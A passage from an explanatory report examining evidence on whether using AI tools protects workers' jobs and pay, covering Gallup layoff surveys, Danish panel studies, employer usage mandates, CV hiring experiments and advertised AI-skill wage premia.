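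Outsourcing is harder to rule out. About 58 percent of the firms employed technical workers in India. If AI made it easier to move junior work there, hiring would fall at home and rise in India. After the review, technical hiring fell by an estimated 6 percent in India and 3 percent in firms' home countries, but the estimate for India is too imprecise to exclude a rise of about a third. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that their gap among young workers broadly remained after they considered outsourcing.

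The timing of Claude Code's launch suggests it may have contributed to the recovery in postings, but a rebound from the earlier decline is a simpler explanation. The exposed occupations that lost the most postings between 2022 and 2026 have generally gained the most in the past year. That could happen without AI, because those occupations had the most postings to recover.

The evidence therefore suggests that coding tools reduced junior hiring and raised the requirements for experienced hires at large firms, but that the boom and its end account for much of the overall slump. Nobody has yet run a comparably careful test of agents.

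### When nearly every developer uses the tools

The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports 83 percent for 2026. That figure is only roughly comparable with the earlier ones, because Stack Overflow changed the question in 2026 and respondents choose to take part, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*.

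In a European survey by the jobs site DevITJobs, 94 percent of respondents said their workplace uses AI tools. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 45 percent write half or less of their code themselves.

Suppose 100 developers apply for 20 jobs and employers choose at random among the applicants who use AI. If 44 applicants use it, each of them has a 45 percent chance of a job. If 83 use it, the chance is 24 percent, and if all 100 do, it is 20 percent, the same as if nobody did. As in the ten-worker example, everyone has a reason to adopt AI, especially where employers require it, but each user benefits less as more developers adopt it.

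Developers' use of AI tools still varies widely. In an April 2026 survey by Stack Overflow (2026), 59 percent of respondents used agents at work, up from about 32 percent a year earlier, while 21 percent used no AI. Among daily AI users in the main 2026 survey, 31 percent spent four or more hours a day with the tools. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. According to Jellyfish, agents now open nearly half of all pull requests at the companies furthest along in adopting them.

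Developers seem to get more out of AI with practice. At the company that doubled its output, developers' pull requests rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and by about 50 percent with accumulated use. This is better evidence that learning the tools helps than a comparison of users with non-users, because it tracks the same developers over time. But the company measured output in pull requests, and developers who kept using AI may have had work that suited it.

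An advantage from practice with AI tools will probably shrink as more developers gain experience. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 79 percent of those looking to learn something new wanted to improve their AI skills, and 52 percent were learning new coding skills. For a developer who already uses AI every day, coding skills may well be more useful to learn, because they help with judging what an agent produces.

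## Workers who use the tools compared with workers who do not

Most software developers now use AI, which leaves few non-users to compare them with. But in February 2026, only half of all employed American adults told the polling company Gallup that they used AI in their job at least a few times a year, and 13 percent said they used it daily, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. Researchers can therefore compare how often users and non-users keep their jobs across the whole workforce. The two groups differed in many ways before ChatGPT existed, however, so a difference in job retention may not be due to AI use.

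### Who uses the tools

People who use AI at work tend to be better paid, better educated and more senior than those who don't. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. In the first wave, nearly half of workers with graduate degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 37 percent of college graduates and about 20 percent of those with a high school diploma or some college.

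Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, used Gallup's employee panel to study frequent AI use, meaning several times a week or more. By early 2026, about 46 percent of employees earning at least $180,000 were frequent users, compared with 19 percent of those earning under $48,000. Senior leaders were about twice as likely to be frequent users as staff who manage nobody.

Use also varies by age and sex. About 52 percent of South Korean workers use generative AI for work, and use is highest among people in their twenties and thirties, according to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) reports that 12 percent of 36,600 workers interviewed in 35 European countries in 2024 used generative AI for their job. Men used it more than women, and the gap was concentrated in the most exposed occupations. Henseke also cites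 a Danish finding that women in exposed occupations were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it, and that the gap persisted between coworkers with the same mix of tasks.

Exposure scores are only a rough guide to who uses the tools. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* that the scores predict between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than their exposure suggests, perhaps because of modest technology skills or data privacy rules. Many of the workers whom a layoff would hurt most are therefore also among the slower to adopt the tools.

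Employers strongly influence who uses AI. In Makridis's data, employees who say their organisation has a clear AI strategy are 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, after accounting for personal characteristics. But employees seem to infer whether there is a strategy from how their managers behave day to day, so the measure partly reflects how well a workplace is run.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found a similar pattern in Denmark in late 2024. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers in exposed occupations had used one at work and 7 percent used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and offered training, the shares were 93 and 28 percent. A firm's size, age and productivity barely predicted whether it encouraged use. Similar workers in similar firms often faced quite different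 policies, which helps researchers separate the effect of the tool from the ambition of the person using it.

### Gallup's comparison of laid-off and employed workers

The most direct evidence that AI users keep their jobs comes from Gallup's February 2026 survey of more than 23,000 US workers. The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk* reports that 660 of them were out of work because their employer had eliminated their job. Gallup asked employed and laid-off people how often they used AI, then estimated with a statistical model how AI use and industry related to the likelihood of a layoff.

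The first two rows of the table below show the shares of each group from James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. They define non-users as people who use AI once a year or less.

| | Laid-off workers | Employed workers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 62% | 50% |
| Frequent users | 22% | 28% |

| Estimated risk of a layoff | People who use AI less | People who use AI more |
|---|---|---|
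| Technology workers (less than monthly against at least monthly) | 18% | 6% |
| All industries (non-users against users) | 5% | 3% |

The figures for all industries come from *AI literacy emerges as new fault line in tech layoffs* and fit the first table. If non-users make up 62 percent of laid-off workers and 50 percent of employed ones, a non-user's odds of being in the laid-off group are about 1.6 times a user's ((62 ÷ 50) ÷ (38 ÷ 50)). So non-users were at greater risk, but 38 percent of laid-off workers used AI.

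The threefold gap in technology gets most of the attention but has the least data behind it. Only 13 percent of the laid-off workers came from that industry. If the raw counts follow that share, the estimate is based on about 86 people, whom Gallup divided by how often they used AI. James and Pendell report the same pattern when they move the cutoff from monthly to weekly use, so the result doesn't depend on that choice. Still, the true ratio could easily be well below or above three.

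The gap remained after Gallup accounted for age, education, type of industry and time since the layoff. Gallup did not account for the worker's occupation within the industry, which may matter a good deal. For example, a technology company might have 1,000 developers, 900 of whom use AI, and 1,000 recruiters, office staff and others, 300 of whom do. If it cuts 5 percent of the developers and 20 percent of everyone else without considering who uses AI, 105 of the 1,200 users lose their jobs, or about 9 percent, compared with 145 of the 800 non-users, or 18 percent. Non-users are then twice as likely to be laid off, even though AI use had no effect on who was cut.

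James and Pendell concede that the gap may reflect skills, role type or other factors they didn't measure. Sceptics quoted in the trade press add that early adopters tend to be adaptable and engaged, and that employers have always been reluctant to lose such people.

Some details in the survey count against this explanation, though. Across all industries, 37 percent of laid-off workers had held technical or professional jobs, the same share as in the workforce, and managers were about as common in both groups. Technology and fully remote workers were both over-represented among the laid-off. Technology workers use AI the most, so their over-representation should have raised the share of AI users among the laid-off, yet that group contained more non-users. Differences in broad job type therefore probably don't explain the whole gap, but differences between roles inside a technology company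 still could.

Gallup counted people who were unemployed because of a layoff at the time of the survey, so a developer who lost a job in October and found another by January would count as employed. AI users may therefore be less likely to lose a job, or quicker to find the next one, and a single survey can't separate the two.

Timing also complicates the comparison. Eighty percent of the laid-off workers had lost their jobs within the past year, when fewer people used AI. The share of employed workers using it at least a few times a year rose from 46 to 50 percent in the last quarter alone, so someone who left work in mid-2025 had less time to take it up. Gallup adjusted for time since the layoff, but employed workers have no layoff date, and it isn't clear how well the adjustment accounts for rising use.

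Only 1 percent of the laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. Most mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role. By contrast, companies cited AI for about 40 percent of the job cuts they announced in May 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Workers may not know why their employer chose them, and executives may prefer to blame AI rather than poor business results. These figures don't establish how often AI led to a layoff or whether using it would have helped workers.

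Gallup also has a commercial interest in the result, since the article ends by inviting employers to measure AI adoption across their workforce with Gallup's help. That is no reason to doubt the numbers, but it may explain why the article goes beyond the data by recommending AI use as an indicator of how well prepared a workforce is.

Gallup could probably run a much better test with data it already has. Its panel has followed employees since 2023, so it could compare people who used AI in 2024 with people in the same occupation who did not, and see who had lost a job by 2026. That would fix the problem of timing and reduce the problem of role, but it would not rule out the possibility that more capable people adopt AI sooner.

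### Danish workers before and after ChatGPT

Humlum and Vestergaard followed the same people over time by linking survey answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation. With Denmark's statistics office, they invited 115,000 workers to take the survey in late 2024, and about 25,000 at 7,000 workplaces did. The workers came from 11 occupations with high exposure to chatbots: accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisers, human resources staff, IT support specialists, journalists, legal professionals, marketing professionals, office clerks, software developers and teachers.

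Workers who use chatbots earn more than those who do not, but records from before ChatGPT show that the whole gap already existed. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, and users without encouragement earned about 4 percent more. These figures allow for age, sex, experience and occupation.

Humlum and Vestergaard then used difference-in-differences to test whether the gap between users and non-users had widened since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By December 2024, chatbot use had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction.

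The researchers checked whether the small average hid large gains for people who use the tools seriously. They found no effect on pay among daily users, people who had started in the first year, people who said they saved more than an hour a day, or people with the full set of employer support. They also found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, although those estimates are less precise. When it came to their own earnings, 97.7 percent of users and 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had made no difference.

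This is puzzling because, by the standard argument, rival employers will pay more for a worker who becomes more productive. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may overestimate how much time they save, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or may accept the same pay in return for easier work. Employers also seem to have adjusted by rearranging tasks. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and about 17 percent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new ones, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use.

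Comparing users with non-users can't detect harm that falls on both, so the researchers also looked at the 11 occupations together. The occupations' combined share of all hours and earnings in Denmark had stayed stable at about 20 percent.

### Moves to better-paid occupations

After ChatGPT came out, users did become more likely than non-users to switch occupation. By December 2024 they were working more hours in a new occupation than non-users were, by about 4 percent of a full-time job. The moves were most common into IT support and, to a lesser extent, office clerk jobs, where newcomers need no licence and can often choose their own tools. There were no such moves into teaching or accountancy, which require years of prior study. Users who switched went to occupations that pay better on average and where chatbots are more useful.

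This fits the idea that chatbots help people do work they haven't trained for. It is also the best sign in the Danish data that learning the tools may help a worker, because users and non-users switched at similar rates before ChatGPT.

The direction of cause is uncertain, however, because the survey recorded who used chatbots in late 2024, after many people had moved. Someone who has just started in IT support has more questions to ask a chatbot than a colleague with ten years' experience, so moving may have led to chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility.

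The reported gain in pay may also be partly due to changing occupation. Earnings of users who switched occupation grew 12 points faster than those of other Danish workers who had a job at both dates. Most of those other workers presumably stayed in the same occupation, and people who switch often do so for better pay. A fairer comparison would be with non-users who also switched.

### Danish employers and young workers

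Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the ADP payroll study of American firms. Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no more at workplaces that had encouraged chatbot use than at others. Total hours at those workplaces changed by no more than 2 percent relative to others, and the share of early-career workers changed by no more than a third of a percentage point.

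That limit caps how much of the decline in the early-career share chatbots could explain. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbot use. If the early-career share had fallen by 0.33 points at every one of them, the overall share would have fallen by 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. It actually fell by about 0.6 points, so adoption could account for at most a quarter of the decline. People who worked at these firms before ChatGPT came out also kept their hours and were no more likely to change occupation, whether or not their employer later encouraged chatbot use.

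The calculation leaves out firms that hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to do the work, which Humlum and Vestergaard mention as a possible cause. It also leaves out chatbot use at workplaces that did not encourage it, where 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot. Meng and Chen calculate that the Danish results do not rule out job losses equal to about a third of the working time that chatbots save, if all the losses fell on young workers.

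Another study of Danish firms, *Prompting Change* by Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) of Denmark's central bank, reached a different conclusion. It compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never did. Over two years, employment at the adopting firms fell about 8 percent below its earlier trend, mostly because they hired fewer people under 30. Average wages didn't change.

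Both studies use Danish official records, so the conflict must come from how they compare firms. Bonin and colleagues compare firms that adopted AI with firms that never did, while Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces that promote chatbots with others where many staff use them unprompted. The first contrast is sharper, so it should make an effect easier to detect. But it relies on projecting each firm's growth before 2023 forward in a straight line. If firms that adopted AI had hired unusually fast after the pandemic, their growth would have slowed anyway, and the slowdown would be wrongly attributed to AI. Employment grew in both groups, so the 8 percent is a shortfall against a projection.

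*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked 21,559 US firms' spending on AI to records of their staff. The heaviest spenders increased employment by about 10 percent after adoption and entry-level employment by 12 percent, while light spenders saw no significant change. Firms that expect to grow probably spend more on everything, so AI may not have caused the hiring. Two of the three researchers work at Ramp, the company whose payment records they used.

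Researchers therefore still disagree about whether the effect on hiring is positive or negative. The two Danish studies agree that little changed for people who already had a job, since Bonin and colleagues found that firms adjusted by hiring less rather than by losing more staff.

### How the American and Danish results can both hold

Gallup found that workers who used the tools were safer, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that using them made no difference. The table shows how their methods differed.

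| | Gallup | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Country and date | United States, February 2026 | Denmark, up to December 2024 |
| Workers | All industries | 11 exposed occupations |
| Outcome | Out of work after a layoff | Earnings, hours and occupation |
| Comparison | Users and non-users at one date | The same people before and after ChatGPT |
| Main result | Non-users more often laid off | No average effect on earnings or hours |

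Humlum and Vestergaard drew their sample from people who were working in the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it excludes anyone who had lost such a job by then and hadn't found another like it. Their comparison of individual workers therefore can't show whether using a chatbot in 2023 saved anybody from a layoff that year. It mostly measures how users who kept their jobs fared compared with non-users who kept theirs.

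Outside technology, the Gallup and Danish results barely conflict. Suppose Gallup's figures for all industries are right and entirely due to AI, so that 3 percent of users and 5 percent of non-users are out of work. If everyone still employed earns the same, users' average earnings would be about 2 percent higher than non-users' (97 ÷ 95). That is about the smallest difference the Danish estimates can rule out, and the Danish workers had only six months after sampling in which to lose their jobs.

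The findings conflict more in technology. A 12-point difference in layoffs would be visible in almost any data, yet the Danish study found nothing significant for software developers, although its margins of error were wide. The timing of the studies probably matters most. In 2024 developers mainly used chatbots and code completion. By early 2026 many had agents, and American technology firms were still shrinking after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. Unlike a growing employer, one that is cutting staff has to choose between users and non-users.

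The Danish setting may matter less than one would guess. Humlum and Vestergaard describe Denmark's hiring and firing costs as low and similar to those in the United States, and most workers in the occupations they studied negotiate pay every year.

Selection could also explain why the findings differ, without any change over time. A survey like Gallup's, run in Denmark in late 2024, would have found users earning 4 to 9 percent more, and readers might have credited AI. Only earlier records showed that AI had not caused the difference. Gallup's layoff gap has not been checked against earlier records, and some of it would probably disappear if it were.

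### Other evidence on AI use and job loss

Few other researchers have linked a person's own use of AI to what later happened to their job. In a poll of 1,250 employed adults, described in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI, 6 percent said they had moved into a role that AI created, and 9 percent said they had received a promotion connected with AI between 2023 and 2026. The poll probably understates job losses because it leaves out people who lost a job and haven't found another.

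Workers who use generative AI don't feel protected from losing their jobs to it. Hartley and colleagues asked workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. Those who used it at work put the chance at 25 percent on average, and those who didn't at 18 percent. An extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate about 3 percentage points higher, even among people of similar background in the same broad occupation.

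Fear also varied with what people used AI for. The more fearful users were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and technology design, which are often the core of their job, while the less fearful used it more for writing. Hartley and colleagues think people learn from experience how much of their work the software can do. But fear is a poor measure of actual risk, and the same researchers found no significant rise in layoffs in more exposed occupations.

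Ahn and Carollo, economists at the US Federal Reserve, come closer to measuring actual use than studies based on exposure alone. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), they combined exposure scores with the share of job advertisements in each industry that ask for AI skills. After large language models arrived, workers who scored high on both measures found it harder to get a new job than other workers did, but their rate of job loss changed no more than anyone else's. These workers also changed activities within the same job more often, much as the Danish workers did.

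This supports Gallup's finding that few people blame AI for a layoff. Like the payroll figures on departures, it fits poorly with the slogan. But the measure covers industries and occupations, so it can't show which workers an employer kept.

### Employers who require or reward AI use

Some employers now make AI use a condition of doing well at work. In 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, shared a memo describing AI use as "a baseline expectation". Hartley and colleagues report that firms increasingly consider staff's AI adoption in annual performance reviews. The cybersecurity company Mimecast also does this but gives employees no credit for time saved, according to Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*. Executives have also said in surveys that they would consider cutting staff who refuse to use AI,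 though they may not follow through.

Such policies can produce Gallup's result even if AI makes no one more productive. If a company counts how often each person uses its chatbot and starts with the lowest users when it cuts jobs, frequent users will keep their jobs more often. Using the chatbot then does protect the individual, so it would be sensible to use it, but the protection lasts only as long as the employer's rule. The rule doesn't raise the number of jobs, just as training all ten workers in the fixed-demand example still left eight jobs.

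Jim Harter, chief scientist of Gallup's workplace practice, told Bloomberg (in an article reprinted by The Spokesman-Review) that employers may be looking at how often people prompt a chatbot each week. He thought this was the wrong direction because staff would overuse the tools to raise their counts.

A field study suggests Harter is right. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Many more people tried the assistant, but their monthly counts clustered at exactly 200, and 31 percent of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

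The company later halved the target to 100, at different times in different branches, which let the researchers compare branches that had changed with those that hadn't yet. Queries fell by 30 percent, and about 90 percent of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 percent.

The rule got people to try the tool, so a modest target may be worth having. But the count was a poor guide to who was using AI well. A manager who ranked staff by it would have rated someone who sent the same question fifty times as an enthusiastic user.

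Workers seem to exaggerate their success with AI fairly often to impress their bosses. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees feel they must use AI even when it slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) describes research in which workers exaggerated their AI skills for fear of losing their jobs.

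Pressure without guidance may also contribute to burnout. In Makridis's panel, frequent users at organisations without a clear AI strategy reported more burnout than other employees. The link between frequent use and burnout was much weaker where employees thought the strategy was clear.

Known AI use can also count against a worker. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and colleagues asked supervisors whether they would trust an employee's report. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the work itself. They trusted the report 68 percent of the time when the employee hadn't used AI and 24 percent of the time when the employee had. The penalty appeared even at workplaces that encourage AI.

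These judgments came from an experiment, not real promotion decisions, and supervisors who could read the report might have cared less about how it was produced. But some managers have begun to act on similar feelings. The chief executive of a technology recruiting company banned AI-written internal messages after receiving a large number of them. An employee may therefore have to satisfy both a company that counts AI use and a manager who distrusts work done with AI.

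Exaggeration also makes it harder to tell whether using the tools protects workers, because Gallup and the other pollsters rely on workers' own reports of their use. Workers who fear for their jobs have a reason to overstate their use, while those already laid off have much less reason to. If workers also exaggerate in surveys, employed workers will appear to use the tools more than they do, and the gap between them and laid-off workers will look larger than it is. Employers' usage logs would avoid this problem if someone first removed the repeated questions.

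## Hiring experiments and advertised pay

Researchers can avoid both selection bias and exaggerated answers by sending employers fictitious CVs that differ only in whether they mention AI. Any systematic difference in employers' responses must then come from that mention. These experiments measure how mentioning AI changes an applicant's relative chances at the hiring stage, where the payroll data showed young people losing ground in exposed occupations.

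### The recruiter experiment

In August and September 2025, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone showed pairs of fictitious CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States (*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, 2026). The recruiters considered candidates for one of three jobs (office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer) and had to choose which candidate in each pair to interview. They made 22,195 choices.

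The AI skills on the CVs suited each job. Office assistants could automate scheduling and reports, designers could generate images with tools such as Midjourney, and engineers could debug code with AI and build software on language models. Some candidates claimed these skills without a certificate, while others had one from LinkedIn Learning, a university or a technology company.

Recruiters chose between two otherwise equal candidates, so they would have picked each half the time if AI skills made no difference. Listing AI skills raised the chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points. Software engineers gained most. Recruiters picked them about 60 percent of the time if they claimed AI skills and just over 70 percent if they had a LinkedIn certificate. They picked office assistants with AI skills 55 to 60 percent of the time. Designers who only claimed AI skills were picked barely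 more than half the time, and those with certificates 55 to 62 percent. In their written comments, 44 percent of the recruiters for design jobs were negative about AI skills, compared with 25 percent for office jobs and 22 percent for software jobs.

Each choice ends in exactly one interview, so these gains lower the other candidate's chance by the same amount. When listing AI skills raises one candidate's chance from 50 to 62 percent, the other's falls to 38 percent. If both list AI skills, each has a 50 percent chance again.

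### Older and less educated candidates

In many pairs, the candidate with AI skills was about 60 and competed with someone of about 32, or had a lower qualification than the other candidate. Recruiters picked older candidates without AI skills 30 percent of the time for design jobs, 35 percent for office jobs and 38 percent for software jobs. When older candidates had an AI certificate from a university or company, recruiters picked them about 50 percent of the time for office jobs and nearly 50 percent for software jobs.

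The next table shows how much each kind of AI skill multiplied a disadvantaged candidate's odds, calculated from the regressions of Stephany and colleagues. Odds are the chance of being picked divided by the chance of not being picked. An older office assistant with a 35 percent chance has odds of 35 ÷ 65, or 0.54. A company certificate multiplies those odds by 2.1 to give 1.13, or a 53 percent chance.

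| AI skill on the CV | Older engineer | Older designer | Older office assistant | Less educated engineer | Less educated designer | Less educated office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed only | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| LinkedIn certificate | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Company certificate | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| University certificate | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

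Certificates added little. Listing AI skills on a CV without a certificate did better than listing them with a LinkedIn certificate in all six groups, and better than with any certificate for engineers. Stephany and colleagues emphasise one exception, office assistants without a degree, whose chance of an interview rose by up to 25 points with a university certificate. But listing the skills alone did nearly as well for them, and the difference (2.8 versus 2.5) is well within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore good evidence for putting AI skills on a CV but weak evidence for paying for a certificate.

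Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the work. Microsoft benefits if workers think AI skills pay, but it also owns LinkedIn, whose certificates did worst in the table.

### Recruiters' own use of AI

Recruiters who used AI every day or every week picked the engineer with AI skills almost 75 percent of the time. Those who used it once a month or less gave AI skills little weight in any of the three jobs, picking most candidates who had them 50 to 55 percent of the time. A recruiter's belief that AI would transform their industry predicted their choices more strongly than their use of AI did.

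Stephany and colleagues worry that firms whose recruiters don't use AI undervalue AI skills. But recruiters who are enthusiastic about AI may instead overvalue them. The experiment can't show which is true because it didn't observe anyone working.

### Applications to real employers

Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent 1,185 applications to entry-level vacancies in the United Kingdom. Listing AI qualifications made no statistically significant difference to the number of interview invitations.

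*Do AI skills improve employment chances?* (Danilov, Firpo and Niemann, 2024), an earlier draft, describes the method in detail. The applications went out between March and November 2021, one per company, for jobs in finance, human resources, marketing, IT, engineering and logistics. The invented applicant had a master's degree and a year's experience. Half the CVs also listed AI skills, such as machine learning or IBM's Watson, and an online course in AI. Employers invited 8.8 percent of applicants with AI skills to an interview and 7.3 percent of those without.

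The results varied by field. In marketing, 16 percent of applicants with AI skills were invited to interview, compared with 7 percent of those without. The figures were 10 and 4 percent in engineering, but 5 and 10 percent in IT. With about 100 applications in each group in each field, none of these differences is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The gains in marketing and engineering are significant when all positive replies are counted, including requests to call back. An economist's commentary, *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), advises against giving these gains much weight, because some results will pass the test by luck when researchers check many groups.

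The British study's overall result conflicts with the recruiter experiment less than it seems to. Recruiters chose the candidate with a company certificate 62 percent of the time and the rival 38 percent, which is odds of about 1.6. If AI skills had raised the odds of a real interview by the same factor, the invitation rate would have risen from 7.3 to about 11.4 percent, a gain of about 4 points. The smallest gain the British study could reliably detect was 4.2 points, and its margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 4.6. The study therefore can't rule out an advantage as large as the one recruiters gave in 2025.

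### Why the two experiments differ

Few employers outside the technology industry had much use for AI skills in 2021, and ChatGPT didn't exist, but the date may not explain the result, because another experiment from before the boom found a very large effect. Drydakis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects*, sent applications to 1,338 firms in England between August and December 2022, so ChatGPT was available only in the last month. Each firm received applications from two economics graduates of the same university, one who had taken a module on AI in business and one who had taken an ordinary business module. Those with the AI module got interviews at 52 percent of the firms, compared with 30 percent for the others, and almost all of the gain came from large firms.

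A serious weakness of that experiment is that the applicants were only four real people, two men and two women. If one man's cover letter read better than the other's, he had that advantage at all 680 firms they both applied to, and a large number of applications doesn't fix this. Drydakis did have 85 managers rate the applications beforehand, and they saw no significant difference in quality. The result still can't establish what employers in general wanted in 2022, but it makes the date alone a less convincing explanation.

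The type of skill may matter more. The 2021 CVs listed advanced qualifications that the job adverts hadn't asked for, and it isn't clear how an HR assistant would use machine learning. The CVs in the recruiter experiment mostly listed practical uses of AI in the job. However, Danilov and colleagues showed their CVs to 771 people with hiring experience, who considered the AI skills relevant to the jobs. They also thought applicants with AI skills had better digital and cognitive skills but weaker social skills, and were slightly more likely to be overqualified.

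The same survey offers the best evidence that people overstate how much they would reward AI skills. The 771 respondents expected applicants with AI skills to get more interviews, but real employers who received the same CVs invited those applicants at nearly the same rate as the others. A recruiter comparing two similar CVs on a screen will almost certainly notice the one difference between them, whereas a manager with a hundred applications may not read far enough to see it, and each interview also takes an hour of the manager's time.

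A German experiment suggests that the reward for AI skills shrinks when candidates differ in several ways at once. In *The Value of Prompting Skills*, Fleck, Becker and colleagues (2026) asked people who make hiring decisions at 992 firms to choose between trained workers with five years' experience. The candidates differed in their skill at prompting (writing instructions for generative AI), occupational and social skills, gender and expected pay. Prompting skills raised the chance of being hired by 4 to 5 percent, and by 9 percent at large firms. Good social skills raised it by 20 to 34 percent, and gaps in occupational skills lowered it by 14 to 32 percent.

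Prompting skill did not make up for even a slight gap in occupational skills. The recruiter experiment found that AI skills can offset a missing degree, but its less educated candidates had relevant experience. Recruiters may therefore accept someone who lacks a qualification but has done the job before, and still reject a bookkeeper who prompts well but can't do the accounts.

No experiment has changed the date, the type of skill and the method one at a time, so it is uncertain how much each contributes. A large new test with real employers would help most. Cao et al. (2026), in *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*, registered a plan to send 50,000 fictitious applications between February and August 2026 and count the replies. They had published no results by early December. If half of the applications mention AI and employers reply about as often as they did in 2021, the test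 could detect an increase of roughly 0.6 percentage points in the reply rate. Li, Ma and Xu (2024), in *A Field Experiment on the Hiring Gap in AI Skills and Gender*, registered a similar test in China with thousands of CVs, due to end in June 2025.

### Pay in adverts that ask for AI skills

The case for learning AI often rests on pay. In *Skills or Degree?*, Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany (2023) studied about eleven million British job adverts from January 2018 to June 2024. They counted an advert as an AI job if it asked for at least one of 157 skills that Lightcast, a company that collects job adverts, lists under AI and machine learning. These jobs advertised about £50,000 on average, compared with a little under £30,000 for all jobs. The premium over otherwise similar adverts was 23 percent. Stephany writes in the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages* (2026)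 that the premium in the same data is about 13 percent for a master's degree and about 8 percent for a bachelor's.

The consultancy PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*, based on more than a billion job adverts, puts the premium much higher, at 62 percent in 2025, up from 57 percent the year before. This figure compares all AI jobs in a sector with all its other jobs and does not adjust for education, experience or location, although PwC illustrates it with two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills. The premium is largest in consumer markets, at 118 percent, probably because the comparison there is between workers such as a supermarket's data scientists and its cashiers.

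PwC also tells workers that its findings suggest the slogan about losing your job to someone who uses AI is true. Job adverts can't show that, because they don't record who lost a job or why.

Even adverts for the same occupation may differ in ways that affect pay. Suppose a charity advertises for a marketing assistant at £27,000 and lists five skills, while a bank offers £45,000 for a marketing analyst and lists fifteen, including machine learning. Removing machine learning from the bank's list would not bring its salary down to the charity's. In Bone and colleagues' data, AI jobs ask for 15 to 16 skills on average and other jobs for about five. Stephany also reports that American adverts for AI jobs are about twice as likely to offer parental leave and three times as likely to offer remote work. Stephany takes this as a sign that employers compete for AI talent, but it may also mean that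 employers who want AI skills are richer and treat all their staff better.

Advertised pay can also differ from what workers earn. Only 39 percent of the British adverts, and 31 percent of those for AI jobs, gave a salary. Many adverts give a range, and researchers usually take the midpoint. If one Chinese firm offers 10,000 to 30,000 yuan a month and another offers 10,000 to 14,000, the midpoints are 20,000 and 12,000, though a new hire might start near 10,000 at either.

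Xiang (2026), in *Digital Skill Premia, Wage Dispersion, and Skill Complementarity*, found a simple pay premium of 26 to 44 percent for AI and machine learning in 6.9 million adverts from Chinese listed companies. Among adverts with equally wide pay ranges, the premium was 1.1 percent. That comparison may understate the premium, since senior jobs tend to have both higher pay and wider ranges. When Xiang removed extreme salaries instead, the premium was 17 to 18 percent.

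The estimates also vary widely from year to year. Employment Hero's *AI Skills Now Pay 34% More in the UK* (2026) reports that PwC put the British pay premium for AI skills at 11 percent in 2024 and 34.2 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the number of adverts asking for these skills rose from about 112,000 to 180,000, so a change in which jobs asked for them is a likelier explanation than a tripling of their value.

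Following workers from job to job avoids some of these problems. Hellsten (2024), in *Returns to AI skills*, found that people who moved into jobs requiring AI skills got no extra rise in earnings, and concluded that firms were not competing for them on pay.

### Building AI and using it

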